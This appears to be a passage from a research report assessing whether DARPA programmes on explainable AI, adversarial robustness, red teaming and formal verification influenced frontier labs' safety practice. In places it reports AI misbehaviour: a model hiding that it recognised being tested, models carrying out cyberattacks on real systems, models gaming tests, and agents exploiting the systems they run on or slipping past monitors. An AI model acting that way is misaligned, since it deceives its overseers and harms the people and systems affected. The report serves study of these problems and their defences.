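| *GAN Dissection*, November 2018 | XAI, number printed as FA8750-18-C000 | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, NSF, NVIDIA |
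| *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, October 2019 | XAI, number printed as FA8750-18-C000 | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, NSF, NVIDIA |

The original paper came out the month before XAI started. It had military funding through the Office of Naval Research, but apparently none from DARPA. The idea of labelling neurons is older. Gunning and Aha cite a 2015 paper by Bolei Zhou and others for the Raytheon BBN team's approach, and acknowledge that techniques for tying concepts to parts of a network existed when DARPA planned the programme. DARPA picked a promising line of research and helped it grow. A search for the full contract number would miss the last two papers in the table, which makes the funding harder to trace.

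### The labs' own line of research

Accounts from inside the labs trace interpretability research to other origins. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to open the black box and understand all its pieces. Amodei warns that his own experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his account. Olah worked at the same three companies, which presumably paid for the research. No evidence has emerged that DARPA funded it.

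Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that the field began by studying neurons and circuits (connected groups of neurons) in an image model called InceptionV1. Some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts together. Researchers therefore began training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the network's activity into cleaner features, which they studied instead of the neurons.

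Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the start-up Goodfire, argues that this was largely a mistake and that most neurons are understandable as they stand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying Goodfire or forming a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. If Cammarata is right, labs may return to studying single neurons, which Network Dissection measured, but their reasons for doing so would come from their own line of research.

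### Interpretability in lab safety practice

An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows what the labs now mean by finding a mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance, when researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. They traced the drop to features for detecting harm and for refusal, which together steered the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Anthropic presents such updates as preliminary, but the suppression test is good evidence that the feature helped cause the wrong answers.

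Interpretability research also informs release decisions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One language model turns the audited model's internal activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In the audit, the descriptions showed that Claude had sometimes recognised it was being tested without saying so. Nothing in the training directly rewards truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

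*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved further from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their output. Another is the need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real systems. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

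Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. Neel Nanda explained the decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and cited as an influential example Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested.

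The labs now ask questions similar to those of DARPA's XAI programme. An investigator studying why a model attacked a real website is asking "Why did you do that?", and a monitor is meant to show when to trust the model. But the labs need these answers because of how their models behaved, and would have needed them without XAI.

### The case for influence

The argument that XAI changed lab safety practice rests on several premises. The easiest to establish is that DARPA funded research on labelling neurons and switching them off. The acknowledgements in the extended paper and later papers prove this.

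People at the labs also know the researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Bau as a co-author, along with Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic and Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. Lindsey and Nanda are the two who explained their teams' new priorities. Writing a paper together counts as contact, but this paper appeared about four years after XAI ended.

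The argument also requires the labs to have taken a particular method or finding from the DARPA-funded work, and the available evidence does not establish that they did. It is unclear whether the labs' main interpretability papers cite *Network Dissection*, and a citation alone would not show that they reused something specific, such as the MIT group's scoring rule or its labelled images. Switching off units in *GAN Dissection* does resemble suppressing the refusal feature at Anthropic, but disabling a part to find out what it does is a very general technique. Anthropic's feature also came from a second model trained to decompose the first, whereas Bau's units were already in the network.

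Finally, the borrowed method would have to be part of a safety procedure. Interpretability in general meets this condition, because it was part of the Claude Opus 4.6 audit. However, the tool used in that audit learned to write free-form descriptions rather than score units against a list of concepts, and it appears to be Anthropic's own invention.

Lab researchers could easily have reached their methods independently. Olah's research and Bau's both followed earlier attempts to visualise what image networks detect. Both examined GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, though Bau and colleagues dissected other networks too. *GAN Dissection* cites a 2018 paper by Olah and others, so the DARPA-funded group knew of Olah's work while XAI was still running. DARPA returned to interpretability with AI Forge after the labs had built their teams.

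DARPA's explainable AI research and the labs' interpretability research began separately, but later borrowing is still possible. The field is small, and its members read each other's papers and sometimes write them together, so ideas probably travel both ways and reuse is plausible enough to look for. It is much less plausible that the labs' work depended on DARPA, because the first Network Dissection paper appeared without DARPA's support and other funders shared the cost of the later ones.

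On the five-grade scale, XAI's link with Google is graded "common funding", since the extended Network Dissection paper credits both XAI and a Google award. The evidence is thin, because the acknowledgement does not give the size of the award and Google was supporting the group before DARPA did. The link with Anthropic, through Sharkey and colleagues, is graded "contact". OpenAI gets no grade because no comparable link with XAI has turned up.

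## Robustness to deliberate attack

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone is trying to make it fail. DARPA's funding is easier to trace here than in interpretability, because university groups that it paid to study attacks on image classifiers went on to study language models.

When DARPA launched GARD, it gave the example of a stop sign that someone had altered so that a driverless car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Good results on thousands of sun-faded signs are evidence that the software is reliable under ordinary change, but not that it can withstand an attack, because an attacker looks for the rare input that fails. For this reason, DARPA left general resistance to noise out of GARD.

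A chatbot that refuses harmful requests is not necessarily robust to attack. In an experiment in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), researchers gave a small language model extra training on refusals. The success rate of plainly worded harmful requests fell from 95 to 89 per cent, but the success rate under attack fell only from 96 to 95 per cent.

### GARD's aims and tests

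*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA's solicitation for the programme, describes an arms race in which attackers soon found a way round each new defence. One promising defence was adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately altered inputs to a model's training data. It protects against any attack that keeps to a set type and size of alteration, but it is slow, and other types of alteration still work. DARPA wanted a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests of which defence works best in which situation.

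GARD was planned to run for 48 months in three phases. Every team building defences had to work on still images and on audio, video or both. Text was optional, as were infrared and lidar, so language was marginal to GARD from the start. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

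DARPA planned to score a defence by how much of the lost accuracy it recovered. Let *N* be the system's accuracy without an attack and *P* its accuracy under attack with no defence. *M* is its accuracy under attack with the new defence, and *B* with an existing defence chosen as the baseline. The two main scores were

DFOM = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

DIBD = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90 per cent to 10, the baseline defence restores it to 35, and the new one restores it to 60. The new defence has recovered 50 of the 80 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.625. It has recovered twice as many points as the baseline, so its DIBD is 2. For images, the DFOM target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last, and the DIBD target rose from 1.3 to 3. For sound and video, the final DIBD target was 100, which a team could reach only if the baseline recovered no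 more than about 1 per cent of the loss. DARPA does not report on its programme page whether any team met the targets.

A high score against a weak attack is little evidence that a defence is robust. The hardest test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. GARD planned to give attackers more knowledge in each phase, from the ability to query the system in the second to its full details in the third. However, DARPA barred the teams from inventing new attacks for their research. The testers were to adapt published attacks to each scenario, which probably tested defences less severely than a determined adversary would have.

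According to DARPA, Google Research helped researchers practise this kind of testing by supplying a collection of "test dummies", defences with known flaws that they could learn to find.

### A certified defence

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a given size can succeed, whereas testing can show only that particular attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved such a guarantee for a method that works with any image classifier. The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of an image, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer.

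If the classifier gives the top answer with probability *pA* and the runner-up with probability *pB*, then no change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the result, where

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the converted probabilities are about 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is about 0.64. An attacker limited to changes of that size could alter one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or a hundred pixels by 16 levels each.

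Cohen and colleagues derived the formula from the worst classifier that fits the given probabilities. This classifier's boundary between the two answers is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance *d* towards that boundary lowers the probability of the top answer from *pA* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/σ). With only two possible answers, the result stays the same while this probability is above one half, which is true when *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*pA*), again 0.64 in the example. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius.

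In practice, nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying a radius wrongly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this took 110 seconds per image. The method classified 49 per cent of test images correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5, but only 12 per cent with a radius of at least 3. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate.

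DARPA does not appear to have funded this result. The only grant in the acknowledgements is from the Bosch Center for AI, where Zico Kolter also worked. The paper appeared in February 2019, the same month DARPA published GARD's solicitation. Other researchers had already proposed the basic method and proved weaker guarantees for it.

DARPA funded later work on randomized smoothing. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) and *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) all acknowledge GARD. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which shares authors with the original paper, acknowledges DARPA grant HR00112020006. This was probably also a GARD grant, since known GARD grant numbers end in 004, 007 and 010. Researchers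 are still extending the method, most recently in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026).

The guarantee covers small numerical changes to an input, so it does little to protect a chatbot, where an attacker can rewrite the whole message. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* proposes limiting the attacker's computing effort instead, and lists a proof based on such a limit as an open problem.

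### Who uses GARD's tools

The best-known tool associated with GARD, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), is older than the programme. IBM started ART, a library of attacks and defences, in 2018 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, according to VentureBeat. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD after its launch, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the programme "made it better". LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19* credits DARPA with part of the funding.

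Armory, a testbed for running repeatable attacks on a defence, came out of GARD and relies heavily on ART. Two Six Technologies' Armory-library has since replaced the original.

Both tools have users in the Pentagon. *Introduction to HEART* describes a selection of ART's methods packaged for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of testing tools from the Pentagon's AI office. According to the *HEART library* repository, the package is for engineers who test AI models for the Defense Department. Armory-library has received money from DARPA and through JATIC. ART is also still being developed for general use, according to its documentation, *Welcome to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*.

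Draper wanted private companies to use the tools too, and some probably do, but no known system card from a frontier lab reports a test with ART or Armory. The sample notebook for Armory-library tests a classifier of food photographs, a very different task from checking what a chatbot will say or what an agent will do.

### Red teams in the field and in the lab

DARPA's *SABER* page argues that researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings, so the risks to AI on a real battlefield remain largely unknown. The programme aims to build an exemplary red team to attack existing military systems in the conditions where they would operate. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase.

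Most of that time goes to two nine-month exercises, according to DARPA's briefing slides for bidders. In the first, an unmanned ground vehicle tries to cross difficult terrain while the red team tries to slow it by interfering with its perception. In the second, a drone attempts a reconnaissance or strike mission and the red team tries to make it fail. The red team may use physical, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques as well as attacks on the model, provided the effect is on the AI. Each exercise contains four experiments, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and DARPA told bidders that each experiment would last at least seven days.

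DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness as

*E* = 1 / (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

where *P* is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal, *T* and *C* are both 0.5, and the vehicle still manages 80 per cent of its normal speed. Then *E* is about 1.67. If the team gets the speed down to 40 per cent with the same time and cost, *E* rises to about 2.14, an improvement of 29 per cent. DARPA's target is a 20 per cent improvement by the third experiment, and it hopes for 40 per cent by the fourth. The score can also rise because the attacks became quicker or cheaper, so it is a better measure of the team than of the vehicle's safety.

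A frontier lab's red team looks for harmful answers from a general-purpose model, or harmful actions if the model is an agent that acts through software. The adversary it imitates may be anyone with an account or an outsider who wants to turn an agent against its user. Neither needs equipment near the target. The lab can then act on the results, whereas SABER only assesses. DARPA told bidders that making the vehicles more robust was out of scope, although SABER's red team would share feedback with the vehicles' operators.

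Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that companies were making progress with red teaming for language models but were not focusing on older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. He also complained that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the sensors, data links and software around it. The same criticism could apply to tests of AI agents, but a lab could easily learn this from its own incidents.

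Knowledge is more likely to flow into SABER than out of it. When asked, DARPA said that some experience with language models could probably transfer to the programme. Participants in the exercises need a secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. In January 2026, the programme's page listed no performers or results. GARD was much more open. Draper compared its approach to cryptography, where publishing systems for others to attack has improved the technology.

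### DARPA money in language-model research

GARD's clearest link to language models is text watermarking, which hides a pattern in a model's choice of words that a detector can later recognise. Robustness matters here because someone may edit the text to remove the watermark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), from Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, acknowledges a GARD grant. So does the follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023).

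Text watermarking would very likely have developed without GARD. OpenAI was already interested in it, and the first Maryland paper cites a November 2022 lecture by Scott Aaronson, who was then working on watermarking at OpenAI. Other sponsors were also paying for similar research. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), which presents a rival method, credits the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and the NSF. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) had support from the NSF and OpenAI's Researcher Access Program.

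Google DeepMind's own text watermark, SynthID, is the most promising place to look for reuse of a DARPA-funded result. Developers of a new watermark usually compare it with existing ones, and running the Maryland method in that comparison would count as reuse.

Kolter's work on language models also had DARPA support, but apparently not through GARD. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which Kolter wrote with Matt Fredrikson and others, credits an agreement with DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory whose number dates from 2015, four years before GARD. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) does name GARD as the funder of one author.

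The third group is Aleksander Mądry's at MIT. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) developed the best-known form of adversarial training and acknowledges no DARPA funding. Mądry later co-authored *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which acknowledges a DARPA contract. The acknowledgement does not mention GARD, but the contract number is only two away from the ART contract's.

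| Paper | DARPA support | Some other supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None acknowledged | NSF, Google, Sloan |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | None acknowledged | Bosch |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | HR001120C0015, programme not named | NSF, Google, IARPA, Open Philanthropy |
| *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, 2023 | GARD, HR00112020007 | NSF, Navy, Air Force, Amazon, Capital One, Open Philanthropy |
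| *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023 | FA8750-15-2-0277, older than GARD | NSF, Army, Center for AI Safety |

No system card or safety framework that credits one of these DARPA-funded papers with shaping a test or safeguard has come to light.

### Who influenced whom

The table indicates that robustness research had many funders, which is an objection to giving DARPA much credit. Researchers at the labs also helped to found the field. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published an influential explanation of adversarial examples in 2014, while at Google. Goodfellow also worked on CleverHans, an early public library of attacks. The first version of the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) appeared about two years before IBM started ART. By 2019 DARPA counted dozens of published attacks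 and defences. It gave "the Madry defense", which came from research that Google had helped to fund, as an example of a baseline for GARD's teams to beat.

This is a strong argument that the labs did not depend on GARD. They had their own experts and access to a large public literature, so they would almost certainly have tested their models against attack without it. The argument is weaker against reuse, because the labs could have reused work that DARPA funded only in part.

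Technical differences make reuse less likely, though. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, another paper from Goldstein's group, found that filtering or rewriting suspicious inputs worked much better for language models than similar defences had for images. The paper warned that better attack algorithms could remove this advantage. Adversarial training looked less attractive, because generating attacks on language models took far more computation. The labs' filters are closer to filtering and rewriting inputs than to most of what GARD set out to build. The group also borrowed from a lab, using red-team prompts published by Anthropic for its experiment on refusals.

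The link from GARD to Google therefore gets the grade "common funding". Google supported Mądry's research on robust training, and DARPA later supported his work with Tramèr and colleagues on testing defences. Google Research also worked directly with GARD's teams. The link from Google to GARD gets a higher grade, "reuse", because GARD included Google's collection of flawed defences in its toolkit. The robustness papers alone do not justify a grade for OpenAI or Anthropic, although Mądry's later move to OpenAI could change that for OpenAI. SABER has no grade in either direction because DARPA has published so little about the work of the programme's red team.

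## Guarantees by proof and by measurement

Besides testing systems by attacking them, DARPA has paid for research on guarantees, a word that covers three different claims:

- A proof establishes that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do. It covers every possible input, including those nobody tried.
- A verified monitor keeps a learned component, such as a neural network, within set bounds. Engineers prove that the monitor works and leave the network unproved.
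- A statistical bound limits how often a model fails. It comes with a level of confidence and applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

A delivery drone steered by a neural network could have three kinds of guarantee. A proof could establish that its radio software never obeys a command without valid credentials. A monitor could take over whenever the drone approached the edge of its permitted area. Test flights could support the claim that, in similar weather, the network misjudges fewer than one landing in a hundred. Any one of these guarantees could hold even if the other two failed.

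### HACMS

DARPA started HACMS to find out whether proofs could keep hackers out of real vehicles. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), attackers had no physical access to a vehicle but knew everything about it, including its source code, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Each team had an open test vehicle and a restricted one. The air team used a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots.

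A professional red team first spent six weeks testing the unmodified vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. It made the quadcopter stop responding to its operator in mid-flight, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The team also reached Little Bird's flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers, according to DARPA, had been confident that the aircraft was immune to such attacks.

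In the first of three 18-month phases, the air team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. The company Galois created Ivory, a programming language for code that cannot misuse memory. The team produced about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and proved three main properties of it. The software was memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks. It dropped any message that was malformed or lacked credentials. Any valid message that reached the aircraft would eventually reach the motor controller, although an attacker could still jam the radio. The red team had another six weeks and the full source code, and failed to get in. The rebuilt quadcopter could do almost everything the original could, except that it had only about 80 per cent of the original's satellite navigation between waypoints.

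The second phase was more realistic, because few owners can replace all the software in a vehicle. The team divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One held verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground, and the other ran Linux and an unverified camera application. This time the red team started with administrator rights inside the Linux partition. It destroyed the camera application in flight but could not leave the partition or disrupt the flying. The same approach worked on Little Bird, even in a test with two pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it handled.

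In the third phase the researchers added a monitor called a geofence, which overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a defined area. They proved the geofence code correct and protected it from tampering. Malware loaded by a dishonest maintenance worker could not make Little Bird leave the area, and neither could a camera that arrived with malware installed. A geofence works regardless of why an aircraft is misbehaving, so the same design could in principle restrain a neural network.

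The guarantee is strong because the proofs ruled out certain attacks, not because the red team failed, since the team had only six weeks and the rules barred physical attacks. The red team helped check whether the proofs' assumptions held in a real aircraft.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The partitions depended on seL4, a microkernel, which is the part of an operating system's code that must run with full control of the hardware, kept as small as possible. Its developers at NICTA, a civilian research organisation in Australia, had proved it correct before HACMS began. Fisher and colleagues say it was one of two existing pieces of verified software that were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme.

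According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), the central proof shows that the kernel's C code implements its specification. A specification can be bad, so the developers also proved that this one enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. Another proof shows that the compiled program behaves as the C code does, which removes the need to trust the compiler. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the developers have since finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

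These proofs still rest on assumptions about the boot code, a little assembly code and the hardware. They apply only to a single processor core, and they do not rule out a program leaking secrets through the timing of its actions. Bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler, show why the assumptions matter. Researchers who stress-tested C compilers found 325 bugs, and the ones in CompCert were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its description of the hardware. In six years of computing time, the tests found no case of CompCert's verified core producing wrong code.

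Fisher and colleagues put the cost of seL4 at two person-years to design and write, eleven to prove and nine to improve the tools. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, *n*. Splitting a system into *k* equal and independent modules would ideally reduce it from *n*² to

*k* × (*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*

so ten modules would take a tenth of the effort. The parts of a microkernel depend on each other too much for this to help, but the formula explains why HACMS verified only the software that protected everything else.

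DARPA can point to users outside the programme. Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that a US defence authorisation act required the Pentagon to study HACMS's tools. According to DARPA, the Air Force is bringing formal methods into its MQ-9 Reaper drone programme. NIO sells electric cars that run seL4. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to try to steal a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded.

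### Proofs about systems that learn

A proof about a program may no longer hold once the program changes. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme addressed this problem for vehicles that keep learning in use, where engineers have to keep renewing the evidence of safety. Monitors can help, but some are much harder to build than a geofence, which needs only the aircraft's position. A monitor that stops a car from hitting pedestrians needs their locations, which may have to come from another neural network. The proof would then cover how the monitor responds to a reported pedestrian, but not whether the network reports every pedestrian.

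ANSR tries to reduce the unproved part by combining learning with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit facts and rules. People can inspect the rules and sometimes prove things about them. However, a network may still have to turn camera images into facts. It is unclear whether results from Assured Autonomy or ANSR have reached a frontier lab.

CLARA continues in this direction. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists planning, supply chains and treating patients with several conditions among the programme's possible applications. In the medical case, a learned model might estimate the patient's risks while a reasoning system checks the proposed drugs for known interactions. The combined system would have to explain its advice logically from end to end.

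Each CLARA award is worth up to $2 million and covers a first phase of 15 months and an optional second phase of nine. Some teams will develop methods, and others will build a library that lets those methods work together. The teams are to produce open-source software, which labs could easily reuse. However, the programme manager calls the work exploratory in slides for bidders, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026). CLARA's planned start is June 2026, so it can hardly have influenced any lab yet.

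### From HACMS to Guaranteed Safe AI

The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal of 2024 would extend proof from a program's behaviour to an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The HACMS geofence is a simple version, with a line on a map as its specification and a world model that needs little more than the aircraft's position and how it flies. A system that gives medical or political advice would need a model of how people respond to its advice.

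Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally planned to pay a dedicated team to develop specialised AI that could use its mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that ARIA had dropped this plan because frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA decided to broaden the tools instead, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids.

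Dalrymple credited HACMS with proving that formally verified software "can be made meaningfully secure". Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. This is good evidence that a DARPA programme influenced civilian work on AI safety, but ARIA is a public funder, not a frontier lab.

ARIA hopes that labs will use its tools, which it plans to release as open source. A lab could train models on tasks such as proving a firewall correct. Models sometimes learn to pass tests without solving the underlying problem, and a proof checker is harder to fool because the model has to show that its code works in every case. If a lab did this, HACMS would be one of several sources of the method. The labs have also influenced ARIA, whose *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists safety documents from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic among the works that helped shape its view.

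### Anthropic's proofs

The largest known use of proof by a frontier lab started from fuzz tests, a common way to look for crashes by running a program on large numbers of varied inputs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned such tests into statements to prove. They had Claude prove that a program could not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzz test checks only the inputs tried. A proof checker called Rocq verified the results, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

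EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs from 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. The first seL4 proof took about 24 lines for each line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions. Claude's proofs are thus longer relative to the code and establish much less about it, but length matters little when a machine both writes and checks the proofs.

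Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let some inputs overflow the program's memory. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had a similar aim but did not require proofs. The guarantees do not cover multithreaded programs, code loaded at run time, or faulty hardware. The proofs mostly concern crashes, so a library can also pass and still give wrong answers.

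HACMS and Anthropic's project share the aim of replacing tests with proofs, but they treat existing code differently. According to Fisher and colleagues, one of HACMS's main lessons was not to verify existing code. Experts had to work out what the code was supposed to do, so it was easier to write the program and its proof together. Anthropic started from existing code, and the fuzz tests supplied a simple specification. Fisher and colleagues also listed an accurate model of x86 processors, which run most PCs and servers, among the remaining challenges. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that two companies combined frontier models with human experts to produce a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux.

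Anthropic cites seL4 to show how much work verification used to take, and its figure of 20 person-years matches the sum of eleven for the proof and nine for the tools. The company evidently knew of seL4, the kernel at the centre of HACMS's best-known demonstration. But seL4 is famous throughout the field, so citing it is not evidence that Anthropic took anything from DARPA's programme.

### Could proofs constrain a lab's own models?

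In Anthropic's project, a model makes other software safer, but the proofs place no limits on the model. It is unclear whether any frontier lab relies on proofs to constrain its own models. A lab could do so without proving anything about the neural network, by running an AI agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and proving that no program inside can break out. The agent would then be in the same position as the HACMS red team, which had full control of one partition but could not leave it.

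*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. One reason it gives is that agents might try to exploit flaws in the systems they run on. If so, securing software and constraining a model are partly the same task, and the techniques Anthropic has applied to public software libraries could eventually help contain Claude.

Developers can also use a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring during operation was the only approach with demonstrated use in real products. The guarantees from monitoring cover only one or a few steps ahead. One study in the survey found that blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's order and the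 monitor might then block the refund, leaving the customer with neither the goods nor the money.

Critics of proof as a route to safe AI object that nobody can specify "safe" for a general-purpose model. Programmers can define a crash exactly, but there is no formula for a harmless answer to a question about chemistry or divorce. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that automatically translating plain language into formal rules usually produces well-formed statements, but these often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a rule would give false assurance. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Both work for a company that sells verification, which gives them an interest in making this argument, but the survey supports them.

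In a comment on the post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provably safe AI argued that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. Heiser's account of seL4 suggests a way to do this. The kernel's developers could prove particular properties, even though nobody can prove that a specification captures everything people expect of a kernel, because those expectations are informal. HACMS similarly defined an area and kept the aircraft inside it, without defining safe flight.

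This reply is convincing for an agent's permissions, since a lab could specify that an agent writes only inside one folder and contacts only addresses on a list. It is much weaker for what a model tells people, because no simple boundary separates a dangerous explanation of a virus from a useful one. For such threats, the labs have to measure what a model can do.

### AIQ and the limits of testing

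AIQ tries to put such measurement on a mathematical footing. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, complained at the launch that developers give AI systems quizzes as if they were people, DARPA reports. A model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it, so a good score says little about questions outside the quiz. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the programme's solicitation, divides the problem into three levels:

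- At the level of specific problems, researchers use some test results to predict others. They might hide 10 of 100 results and predict them from the remaining 90. DARPA wants predictions within 5 per cent of the true value, so for a task where the model scores 80, a prediction between 76 and 84 would pass.
- At the level of classes of problems, they predict performance across a whole area by working out which skills it combines. A model that can translate and do arithmetic separately may or may not solve an arithmetic problem in French.
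- At the level of natural classes, they start from the area and ask which model design suits it. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available language models, would do better at logical reasoning.

One of the mathematical tools that DARPA suggests is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a quantity can change. Let *f*(*x*) be a model's chance of answering question *x* correctly, and *d*(*x*, *y*) a measure of how different two questions are. If a researcher can prove that

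|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

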